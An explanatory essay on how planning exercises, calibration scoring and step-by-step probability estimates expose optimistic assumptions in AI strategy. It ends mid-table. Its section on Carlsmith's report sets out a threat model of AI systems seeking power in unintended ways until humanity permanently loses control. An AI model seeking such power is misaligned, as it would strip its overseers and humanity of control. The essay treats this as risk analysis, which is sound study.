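# What structured planning exercises reveal about how AI strategists reason

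## What planning exercises are and how they can show an error

A planning exercise is a structured task in which people state a plan, choice or forecast about a set problem, and something then tests or challenges it. Military officers have long trained on wargames. Civilian planners picked up a related method in the 1960s, when Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis at RAND, an American policy research institute (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*). People who plan for advanced AI now use methods derived from both.

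The term "AI strategist" covers anyone who makes or judges such plans, including safety researchers, policy analysts, officials, laboratory staff and forecasters. Some of their plans are public. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing risks as their models improve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Lawfare describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

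Other plans are informal, and someone has to reconstruct them afterwards. *Have we already lost?* (2026) reconstructs the plan that, on its account, the AI safety community followed in 2024. The community would gain time, mainly through companies' voluntary commitments to pause if their models became dangerous. It would use that time to get research out of AI systems that were powerful but not too powerful, and then turn the research into technical and policy solutions. One commenter replied that this was the plan of a single circle, not the whole field.

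A plan like this rests on needed assumptions, which are beliefs that must be true for the plan to work. The 2024 plan assumed that people could get a lot of useful research out of fairly weak AI systems. If they can't, the plan fails however well everyone carries out the rest. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (RAND, 2002) calls such beliefs "load-bearing" and directs planners to the ones that are also vulnerable. Its summary traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making.

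An optimistic assumption is one that a plan needs and that someone holds with more confidence than the evidence supports. A planner who thinks an assumption is 20% likely, and proceeds because every alternative looks worse, is knowingly taking a risk and isn't making this error. The error occurs when the planner comes to believe the assumption is 70% likely because the plan depends on it. According to *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complains about people who assume something doubtful because all is lost otherwise, and complains more about people who convince themselves that it isn't doubtful at all.

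### Why ordinary feedback is missing

An AI strategist may wait years to learn whether a plan worked, with little evidence in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Even if things go well, nobody can rerun history without the plan to see whether the plan contributed.

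There may also be no second attempt. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* uses space probes to argue this. NASA's engineers built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio, so that they could correct mistakes after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact, so they could not correct the mistake.

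*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* calls any action that rests on an assumption a "critical try" with respect to that assumption if its being false would lead to a critical failure. Sipping from a bottle of water is a critical try with respect to poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Having one attempt is alarming only when failure is reasonably likely, and people can lower that likelihood by practising where less is at stake, which is how engineers reached the moon. A reader's comment under *Irretrievability* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects trial and error to teach a lot before any critical try. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a training process based on a similar hope, in which its staff would audit a model as they build it, rewind the training when they see signs of unintended goals or behaviour, and try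 again.

So the dispute is largely about whether the low-stakes trials resemble the high-stakes one closely enough. *Irretrievability* cites the Mars Observer, which NASA lost in 1993 after eleven months in flight. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked and built up in zero gravity over the whole journey, which no test on Earth would have reproduced. Planning exercises are also low-stakes trials, and they resemble the real event much less than a vacuum chamber resembles space. They can test the reasoning of the person who made the plan, but they can't reveal how a superintelligent system will behave.

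### The families of exercise

In a one-attempt puzzle, the participant writes out a complete solution before touching the puzzle, assigns probabilities to the steps, and then tries the solution. In a related exercise, planners break a real plan into steps and give each step a probability.

Scenario writing describes ways the future could unfold, not necessarily the most likely ones. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures to test their policies against and deliberately assigns them no likelihoods. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses the method more narrowly. Someone proposing a policy tries to write one plausible story in which it makes the world better, and looks for the point where the story stops making sense.

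Other exercises challenge the plan directly. In a premortem, planners suppose that their plan has failed and explain why. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or play the planners' opponent.

A tabletop exercise is a discussion or role-play in which participants respond to an unfolding scenario. A referee, which may be a person, a rule or a dice roll, determines what follows from their moves. In Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues run, players act as governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Crisis simulations are tabletop exercises for people who might handle the real emergency. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) convened a simulated committee of the US National Security Council four times for *Infinite Potential*. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises about an AI-generated virus with 119 officials, analysts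 and specialists for a later *Infinite Potential* report. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which studies the security effects of human-level AI, has run hundreds of simulations.

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers score them once events settle each question. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included subject experts and superforecasters, who were chosen for their strong records on short-range questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Some organisers also ask forecasters with opposing views to debate and look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute.

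### Three ways to show an error

These exercises all end before the real outcome is known, but there seem to be three ways they can still show an error.

The plainest evidence of an error is a fact that goes against a participant's answer or probability, such as a puzzle's known solution or a later event. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, provided the participant committed beforehand and in terms an outsider can check. But such facts are available because of how the exercises are designed. Puzzles are built to have known answers, and tournament organisers choose questions that resolve soon. Applying the lesson to a plan for superintelligence takes a further inference, which can fail. In the 2022 tournament, for example, short-run accuracy bore almost no relation to people's views on long-run risk.

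A participant's own judgments can also contradict each other. Suppose a policy analyst gives her plan a 60% chance of success, and later gives a 40% chance to a treaty the plan requires. A plan can't be more likely to succeed than anything it requires, so at least one number is wrong. Written scenarios can contain similar contradictions. While drafting a scenario, the AI Futures Project had the United States and China agree to pause AI development, then noticed that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not yet exist. Its writers then added a crash programme to develop it. Checking for contradictions takes little effort and needs no outside facts, but it doesn't show which judgment to drop, and a planner whose beliefs are all consistent may still be wrong about every one of them.

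The remaining way to find an error is to try to make the plan fail, either by giving it an opponent or by running it again. An opponent looks for the move that the planner assumed nobody would make. The AI Futures Project recommends asking whether every actor in a scenario is already doing what best serves its interests, since a plan often works only because some government or company ignores its own incentives for no stated reason. If a plan succeeds with one group of players and fails with the next, its success depended on something the planner had not listed.

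How strongly a break suggests an error depends on whether the opponent's move was realistic and whether the referee judged its effects sensibly. Planners can dispute both, so they can dismiss a break more easily than a fact. *Irretrievability* mentions French war games of the 1930s that suggested German forces could come through the Ardennes forest. France ignored the results, and the Germans came that way in May 1940.

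Much of what people take away from an exercise is not evidence of an error. Participants may rate the day highly or leave more worried than they came, whether their plan is sound or hopeless. A feeling of progress is also unreliable. *Optimistic Assumptions* describes an attempt at a physics puzzle that involved several approaches, models and estimates and felt very productive, but ended in the wrong answer. The length of a list of concerns can't separate good plans from bad ones either, because any competent group can write down forty worries about any plan. A concern becomes evidence of an error when somebody checks it and finds that the plan doesn't address it.

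Rich Girven, a co-author of the virus exercises, writes that staged crises "inject structured feedback" into a speculative field of policy. They do so only if something in the exercise could have gone against the participants. Otherwise the participants have had a well-organised conversation, which may be worth having but is not a test. The AI Futures Project even warns that writing a detailed scenario can make people more confident while they remain confused about the parts they glossed over.

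### Calibration and the Brier score

When participants state probabilities, we can measure how far off they were. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, says that events forecast with probability *p* should on average occur with frequency *p*. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, reports a poorly calibrated series of 85 rain forecasts, in which it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

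The usual measure of accuracy for a single yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score:

(*p* − outcome)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A planner who gives 70% to an assumption that turns out false scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A colleague who gives it 30% scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
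|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that this formula always gives double the simpler figure for yes-or-no questions, so it is worth checking which formula each study used before comparing their scores.

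Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting probabilities they didn't believe. Suppose a planner believes that an assumption has probability *q* but announces *p*. Her expected score under his rule is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She controls only the first term, which is zero when she announces what she believes. If she believes 40% but says 70% to make the plan look better, she expects a worse score, 0.33 instead of 0.24. If she has already convinced herself of the 70%, the rule can't help, and only the outcome can correct her.

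A single outcome is weak evidence of overconfidence, though, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% takes the 0.49 penalty three times in ten. Five failures out of five would be much stronger evidence. If the forecasts were independent, a calibrated forecaster would fail all five about once in 400 tries (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). Exercises that collect a handful of forecasts from each person can therefore expose gross overconfidence but will miss milder cases.

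A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. In Brier's sample of ten forecasts it rained three times, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, where lower is better. The actual forecaster, who tried to distinguish the wet occasions from the dry ones, scored 0.19.

### Which direction is optimistic

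The Brier score measures the size of a forecasting error, but not whether the error made someone's plan look more feasible than it was. Suppose two people each give a 10% chance that AI will pass some milestone by a certain date, and it does. Both score 0.81. But one of them was trying to get safety rules in place before the milestone, so her forecast was optimistic because it gave her more time than she had. The second part of *Have we already lost?* applies this reasoning to the 2024 plan, judging evidence of faster progress to be bad news to the extent that the plan required more time.

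The other person hopes that AI will soon produce cures. His forecast put them further away than he had hoped, so for him the same 10% was pessimistic. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the reasoning behind a position like his, counting only the interests of people now alive. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that medicine guided by superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching it then raises their life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the threshold would fall to one third. On either figure, delay means deaths that superintelligence might have prevented, so slow progress is bad by this reasoning.

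Published results seldom make the point of view explicit. The Forecasting Research Institute describes superforecasters as "more pessimistic" than experts because they gave lower probabilities to AI progress that then occurred. That description is natural for someone who hopes for progress, but a regulator who needed the extra years would have found those low probabilities reassuring.

The same forecasting error can make one part of a plan look too easy and another look too hard. The 2024 plan needed time, and it also needed AI systems good enough to double or triple research productivity. Someone who underestimated AI progress was too optimistic about having enough time and too pessimistic about having good enough AI systems.

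## Planning a puzzle in one attempt

Raymond Arnold posts as Raemon on LessWrong, an internet forum where many AI safety researchers write. He built an exercise around a puzzle game to practise planning for problems where trial and error is slow, noisy or too dangerous. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, which he published in July 2024, describes how AI strategists put a probability on an assumption their plan needed, then found out almost at once whether it was true.

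The game is Baba Is You. The player pushes blocks around a grid, and some of the blocks are words that spell out the rules. While the words WALL IS STOP stand in a row, walls block the way. If the player pushes one of those words out of line, the character can walk through walls. The whole board is visible from the start, so most of the difficulty is in working out what the known rules allow. A new level may also contain a word or object whose behaviour the player has to guess. In many levels, one or two solutions look promising but don't work.

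### How a session runs

Players normally learn by moving things and seeing what happens, but Arnold forbids this. His instructions, published as *Exercise*, describe a session of two to three hours in which the participant picks an unfamiliar level and only looks at it. They note the details, guess how any new element will behave, and write a complete step-by-step plan, with one or two branches for places where the level might respond differently. Anyone who gets stuck sets a ten-minute timer and lists at least ten ways of getting unstuck, which can be as simple as having a snack.

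Next, the participant estimates how likely each step is to go as expected and considers what else could happen. If another outcome looks more likely than the expected one, they change the plan. They write down the probability that the whole plan will work before touching the controls. After a failure they go back to planning, and after three serious attempts they may play normally. The session ends with ten minutes of reflection on what they could have done better.

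Arnold also asks whether any surprises came where the participant expected them. If a step marked 40% fails, the participant had allowed for that. But if a step marked 95% fails, the participant has misunderstood something about the level without suspecting it, and later steps may rest on the same misunderstanding.

### Nine forecasts, nine failures

Arnold ran the exercise one-to-one with three junior researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Two were new to the game and got through the first couple of levels before reaching a harder one. The third had played before and started near where he had left off.

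According to Arnold, all three then did much the same thing. Each studied the level for a while and said it looked basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. They often added that they wouldn't normally have thought the assumption likely. Each then gave it a probability of about 70% and went ahead. The assumption was false and the plan failed. They did this twice more, each time with a different doubtful assumption that they again gave about 70%. The only change Arnold records is that one participant lowered his probability to 60% on his second or third attempt.

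Suppose eight of the forecasts were at 70% and one at 60%. If the forecasts were independent, a calibrated planner would get all nine wrong with probability 0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.000026, or about once in 40,000 tries. Getting all nine wrong gives an average Brier score of about 0.48, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

But the forecasts weren't independent. Each person made three attempts at the same level, and one misreading of the rules could make all three fail. If each person's attempts always succeeded or failed together, the nine forecasts count as only three, and a calibrated planner who made three forecasts at 70% would miss all of them about once in 37 tries. That is still a bad result, but it is much weaker evidence than the larger figure suggests.

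Arnold's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with another group of young people and saw similar results. One participant was 90% sure of a plan that failed. Arnold doesn't give a count for this group.

He later ran the exercise himself with a mix of younger and more experienced AI safety people, several of whom leaned pessimistic, and he thinks they did better overall. One wrote a correct plan on the first try. Another failed but had given the plan a suitably low probability of working. A participant he calls Bob made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance of working, and all three failed.

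Bob's numbers are unremarkable, since a calibrated planner who gives 50% odds three times will fail all three times in one case out of eight. Bob had expected to be surprised, but the errors came from unexpected places, even in a small artificial world with plenty of time to think. This shook Bob, who left unsure whether to believe in long-term planning at all and rather alarmed by people who talk confidently about events several steps ahead.

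### From "necessary" to "likely"

The three researchers reasoned, roughly, that the level has a solution and that there is no solution without X, so X is true. The argument is valid, and if both premises were certain, X would be certain too, however odd it had looked beforehand.

The second premise is flawed because the researchers treated their failure to find a solution without X as if it meant that none existed. The strength of that inference depends on how thoroughly they had searched, which was much less thoroughly than they thought.

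Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Before studying the level, a planner divides a total weight of 1 among the ways things might stand. X gets 0.05. Some weight goes to other misunderstandings, meaning anything else the planner might have wrong about the level, and some may go to the possibility that no plan works. The rest goes to ordinary solutions that need no unusual assumption. The planner then studies the level and rules out the ordinary solutions. The probability of X is now its share of the weight that is left:

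P(X) = weight of X ÷ (weight of X + weight of other misunderstandings + weight of "no plan works")

| Weight of X | Other misunderstandings | No plan works | Probability of X once the planner is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 | 71% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 5% |

In every row, the planner is stuck and sees no way forward except X. In the top row, this is strong evidence for X, because almost nothing else could explain it. In the bottom row, it is no evidence for X, because the planner had put no weight on an ordinary solution. Being stuck therefore rules nothing out, and X stays at 5%.

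Someone who raises their confidence in an assumption from 5% to 70% is also claiming, usually without noticing, that everything else they might have misunderstood carried a weight of only about 0.02. People who know the game well would find that hard to believe. One experienced player said that after proving to themselves that a level is impossible, they try all sorts of unlikely things, and that the chance of any of them working is below 10%.

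The same player had once spent hours on the game's last level with a plan that was complete except for one obstacle in the middle. They eventually won with a different approach and never got past the obstacle. Only their plan had required getting past it. After a few hours' work on a plan, it is easy to confuse what the plan requires with what the level requires, because the planner no longer thinks about the level apart from the plan.

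Repeating the 70% estimate after a failure is a worse sign than giving it the first time. A planner who considers the top two rows of the table equally likely should put the first assumption at about 41%. If it fails, the top row becomes less believable, because X was supposed to be likely there. If the updated weights carry over, the second assumption deserves about 25%, and if that fails too, the third deserves about 16%. The researchers said 70% nearly every time. Each failure was evidence that they had overlooked a lot, but they seem to have treated it as evidence only against the assumption that failed.

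### Puzzles have solutions

Several readers objected that the game makes this inference look worse than it is. Everybody knows that the designer made the level solvable, so a player who can't find a route has good reason to think they have misunderstood something. That is true, and it is why "no plan works" has no weight in the top two rows. Other readers replied that 70% is still a lot to put on a first guess, because knowing that you have misunderstood something tells you little about what it is.

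The objection has more force against applying the result to AI, because the problem of advanced AI isn't guaranteed to have a feasible solution. A strategist who reasons as the puzzle players did would make two mistakes, overrating their search and taking a solution for granted. The players made only the first, because they were right to assume that the puzzle had a solution. The reader who made this point suspected, from watching people think about AI risk rather than from the exercise, that many of them assume a solution for emotional reasons.

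Another reader asked whether the participants had been able to learn the game first. Arnold answered that the newcomers had passed the first couple of levels under the same one-attempt rule, which he had forgotten when he wrote the post. He conceded that this weakened the post's rhetorical force. If "a couple" means two levels each, then four of thirteen plans worked, rather than none of nine. The early levels are much easier and exist to teach the rules, so results on them are weak evidence about planning under difficulty. They may even have contributed to the overconfidence, since the newcomers had already succeeded on them before reaching the hard level.

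### Forward and backward chaining

Planners can work in two directions. In forward chaining, they start from what they can do now and work out where it leads. In backward chaining, they start from the goal and work out what would have to be true just before it, then just before that.

Arnold thinks forward chaining wastes a lot of effort in this game. Some parts of a level are easy to manipulate, and moving them opens up new options, but often not the ones needed to win. He has noticed a similar problem in strategy games, where he makes choices that gain him 10 extra units of production and then reaches a stage that requires 100. Gaining 100 would have taken quite different thinking, so doing more of the thinking that gained him 10 doesn't help.

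One commenter pointed out that this advice is hard to reconcile with the nine failures. The researchers seemed to have worked backward from the goal to an assumption they needed, and the commenter thought they would have done better to play around. Arnold replied that the researchers had mostly been working forward in their heads, and had invented the assumptions when they got stuck.

But backward chaining can also produce doubtful assumptions. Another player observed that in most puzzle games a single missing step connects the start to the end, so the planner knows what it must connect on both sides. Harder levels of Baba Is You often have two missing steps with an unknown position between them, so the planner knows only one side of each. A plan can then have a firm beginning and end, with a gap in the middle that almost any convenient guess will fill. A participant in a later session repeatedly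 ended up with such plans and found it better to scrap them than to keep repairing the middle.

Arnold sees versions of both problems in AI safety. Researchers who experiment on current models get plenty of feedback, but it isn't clear that their results will apply to superintelligent systems. Theorists who start from the hardest part of the problem get little or no feedback. People in policy can see some ways to exert power, but they don't know whether these affect long-term safety.

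### Whether the result also counts against pessimists

The commenter who raised the point about chaining also made a broader objection, that if the exercise shows people reason badly about unfamiliar subjects, it should cast as much doubt on arguments that advanced AI will end in catastrophe as on hopeful plans.

One reader replied that the researchers' errors all went in the same direction. They believed things because a plan needed them to be true, which is a reason to demand more evidence for plans in particular. Another reader compared plans for AI to new encryption schemes, which usually turn out to be flawed because the designer must get everything right while an attacker needs only one mistake. On this view, general unreliability weakens the case for a plan more than the case against it. The original commenter answered that such arguments can support many different conclusions, depending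 on what someone already believes.

The reply about direction is partly right, but the exercise couldn't have revealed the opposite error. Every level had a solution, and the recorded forecasts came mostly from levels so hard that people failed them. Someone who gave every plan a 10% chance would have scored an excellent 0.01 on each of the nine failures without understanding anything about the game. The mixed group, which included several pessimists, may have done better for the same reason. Arnold has acknowledged some confirmation bias, since his first thought on seeing the results was that they looked just like what Yudkowsky complains about.

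### Practising for one attempt or avoiding it

Dmitry Vaintrob (2025), in *Alignment is not all you need*, accepts that planning a whole level in advance is hard but draws a different lesson. He argues that people should avoid having to solve a complex problem in one attempt, and should work to make sure that AI doesn't put them in that position. He thinks solving such a problem without new insights along the way is basically impossible, at least without superhuman help. He also thinks detailed plans from start to finish can do harm, because they commit people to today's understanding in a field where understanding changes within months. He would prefer researchers to fill the gaps in their understanding before they make such plans.

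Arnold replied that real plans won't run from start to finish, but that people should still be able to explain how their work fits into something that solves the hard parts. He tries to meet both demands by working backward from the problems that someone must eventually solve and forward through nearby goals that give reasonable feedback. A plan in his sense can include experiments and changes of direction. Vaintrob largely agreed and said his complaint was mainly with other posts that had urged alignment researchers to get better at one-attempt puzzles.

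They still disagree about how much the skill is worth. Vaintrob associates holding a long sequence of moves in one's head with being a novice. When he played competitive chess as a schoolboy, beginners took great care over the rule against touching pieces while thinking. Strong players in friendly games moved the pieces freely to show each other positions. These players could have done it in their heads, but their advantage was having better ideas. Arnold says that looking at a board without touching it has helped him even when he is free to experiment, because he notices sooner when he is fiddling pointlessly.

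Neither position settles the earlier dispute over critical tries, which is about whether AI will allow more than one attempt at the part that matters. If it will, Vaintrob's advice to avoid one-attempt situations is plainly better. If it won't, that advice is of no use, and even a modest improvement in planning would be valuable. One commenter argued that a planner asked for a complete plan with no second try should stop and check whether the constraint is real. That seems sensible in either case, as long as the planner is prepared to find that the constraint is real.

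### Planning only for the worlds where the plan can work

Vaintrob also recommends giving up on worlds in which researchers gain no new insight before the decisive step. Some people in AI safety call this "playing to your outs", after the losing card player who plays as if the next card will save them. The player doesn't have to believe the card is coming, because without it they will lose whatever they do.

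Suppose a strategist thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and an 80% chance that it is hard. One project would raise the chance of a good outcome by 10 percentage points, but only if alignment is easy. Another would raise it by 3 points, but only if alignment is hard. The first raises the overall chance by 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and the second by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so she should work on the hard case, although she can do less about it.

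She should choose the first project if nothing helps in the hard case. But "if alignment is hard, we're doomed anyway" repeats the puzzle players' second premise, and may mean only that she hasn't found anything that helps. If she also lets her estimate that alignment is easy drift from 20% to 70%, the first project gets 7 points against the second's 0.9, and the second no longer looks worth considering.

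Arnold is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if those assumptions were false. If the answer is anything other than "nothing," it is still worth planning for the possibility that they are wrong.

### Later runs and a better test

Other people have since tried the exercise, with better results. A mathematician who posts as kaleb reported on a meetup group that used pen and paper. He found one of the recommended levels too easy because he remembered how everything in it worked. Another attendee solved both levels on the first attempt, after discarding many plans that had looked promising. Writing down that a plan had only about a 10% chance of working had pushed this person to look for alternatives. A third got stuck working alone on the first level, then solved the second with a partner after half an hour of ordinary play. Many in the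 group thought the exercise was artificial, since in research they would always try things out first.

A solo player who aimed for about 90% confidence before moving spent around 40 minutes on each of two levels, and both times discarded an initial idea that would have failed. On a third, easier level, they wrote five candidate solutions, each with between 65% and 90% confidence, and all five worked.

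These reports show that people can plan a level in one attempt and can notice a bad plan before carrying it out. But they don't show that the original researchers were unusual, because the later players chose to take part and to post about it, most had some experience of the game, and the levels were different. By then Arnold had picked levels that seemed fair, after realising that people who return to an old game tend to resume at the puzzle where they got stuck. One workshop participant had struggled with such a puzzle for two hours, looked up the answer and decided that they could never have found it.

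The original evidence is also thin. It comes from one organiser's recollections of three people, with no control group. Arnold doesn't know whether the three had any training in calibration, though such training might not have helped much. Arnold himself became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but found that the skill carried over poorly to predictions about things he cared about. He says he can't yet point to a result that clearly shows his methods improve real planning.

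One commenter suggested improving the test by using the game's level editor to build several levels, some of them impossible, and asking participants to write either a solution or a proof that none exists. The commenter expected people to do even worse on this version. It would show whether participants assume without justification that a solution exists, and it would penalise people who expect every plan to fail as well as those who expect every plan to work.

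A comparison group would help isolate how much needing an assumption raises people's confidence in it. Some participants could estimate how likely a new object is to behave in a certain way without having to solve the level, while others made the same estimate as part of their plan. If the first group said 20% and the planners said 70%, the difference would measure the effect directly.

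## Giving each step of a plan a probability

People can estimate each step of a real plan, as the puzzle players did with theirs, and combine the estimates into a total. They list everything that must go right, estimate the chance of each item supposing that all the earlier ones have gone right, and multiply. With three requirements, A, B and C, the calculation is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

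*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which applies this rule to existential risk, notes that the requirements don't have to be independent of each other. But each estimate must be conditional on the earlier requirements being met.

Suppose a plan has ten requirements and the planner gives each a 70% chance. She expects each one to go well, but the plan as a whole has only a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). For the plan to have a 50% chance, the steps would have to average about 93%. A planner who felt comfortable because no single step looked bad can discover this problem in a few minutes.

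Multiplying the probabilities helps expose optimism that comes from overlooking how many things have to go right, but it doesn't correct an overly optimistic estimate for a single step. If she gives 70% to an assumption that deserves 10%, as the puzzle players may have done, her total is seven times too high.

### Judging a story likelier than its parts

The conjunction error is judging two things likelier to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) documented it in a series of experiments in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes one they ran on 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group rated the chance of that same suspension together with a Russian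 invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although any future in which both events happen is also one in which relations are suspended. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

Each analyst saw only one of the two statements, so none contradicted themselves, and the error showed only when the groups were compared. In another of the experiments, people chose a sequence of die rolls and could win $25 if it came up. Many chose a sequence that contained one of the shorter options and was therefore less likely to come up, so a misunderstanding of the word "probability" can't fully explain the error.

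An AI strategist would make the same error by rating "an accident leads the United States and China to sign a treaty" as more likely than "the United States and China sign a treaty". Multiplying the probabilities of each requirement prevents this, because adding a requirement cannot raise the result.

### When multiplying misleads

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky makes the opposite complaint, that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would get through the last two, but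 prediction markets put it at 74%.

Trump went on to win the nomination, but the gap between 25% and 74% is more informative than that single result. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than Silver had thought, so the remaining stages should be easier for him too. Silver seems to have estimated the chances of surviving those stages for the weak candidate he had in mind in 2015.

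Yudkowsky thinks people often fail to condition each step on the success of earlier ones, even when they know the rule, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. He thinks they also leave out other ways of reaching the outcome and avoid extreme probabilities. For example, the markets' 74% implied about 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident to anyone who had read much about overconfidence. If a forecaster never goes above 80%, ten steps will bring any outcome down to 11% or less, so somebody who wants a low answer can get one by adding steps.

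Correlations and alternative routes can change a total a great deal, even when every calculation starts from the same 80%:

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent steps at 80% each | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| Two independent routes, each with five such steps | 1 − (1 − 0.33)² | 55% |
| One route, where success at the first step raises each later step to 95% | 0.8 × 0.95⁴ | 65% |

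Someone who answered 33% in all three situations would give an estimate that is far too low in two of them. Depending on what the steps lead to, they would underestimate a plan's chance of success or the risk of a disaster.

Yudkowsky says he has never used this style of reasoning and advises others not to. That advice seems too strong, since the equation is correct and people can avoid the errors. A commenter who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Another objected that the name "fallacy" lets people dismiss an analysis for having stages, without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky had singled out Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and the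 second commenter thought Kaufman hadn't made the errors.

A third reader still saw a problem with how the steps depended on each other. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, it would probably be for a reason that also made revival more likely, such as cryonics having become popular. Kaufman had about thirty steps, and hardly anyone could think through that many connections. So splitting a question into more steps makes each one easier to picture, but makes it harder to estimate its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded.

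### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the method to a disaster. He was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His argument concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. He gave each premise a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones were true by 2070:

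1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
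6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which destroys most of humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. His 65% for serious damage is conditional on the earlier premises, which already describe a world in which unsafe systems are useful, tempting and much easier to build than safe ones. Without those premises, a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI might seem unlikely. He left a 35% chance that such damage wouldn't happen, partly because smaller accidents might alarm people into acting first.

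Carlsmith anticipated most of the objections to his method. He treated the product as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For example, developers might build these systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. To check whether the number of premises affected the result, he rewrote the argument with three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He put little weight on this check, because he had deliberately made the versions agree and was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also warned that using few premises can obscure how much an argument requires.

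He didn't put much weight on the 5% either. With his low and high estimates for the premises, the total ran from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Modest changes to several premises can produce an increase of that size. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would double the total.

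### Agreement and disagreement among the reviewers

Open Philanthropy invited twelve people to review the report. Their totals ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half of them gave 2% or less. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave only 0.1% to the premise that safe systems would be much harder to build and 0.5% to permanent disempowerment. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

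The table shows his numbers next to the superforecasters' medians from May 2023 and the answers of three reviewers. The reviewers are Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project; the philosopher David Wallace; and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

| Premise | Original report | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 10% | 90% |
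| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
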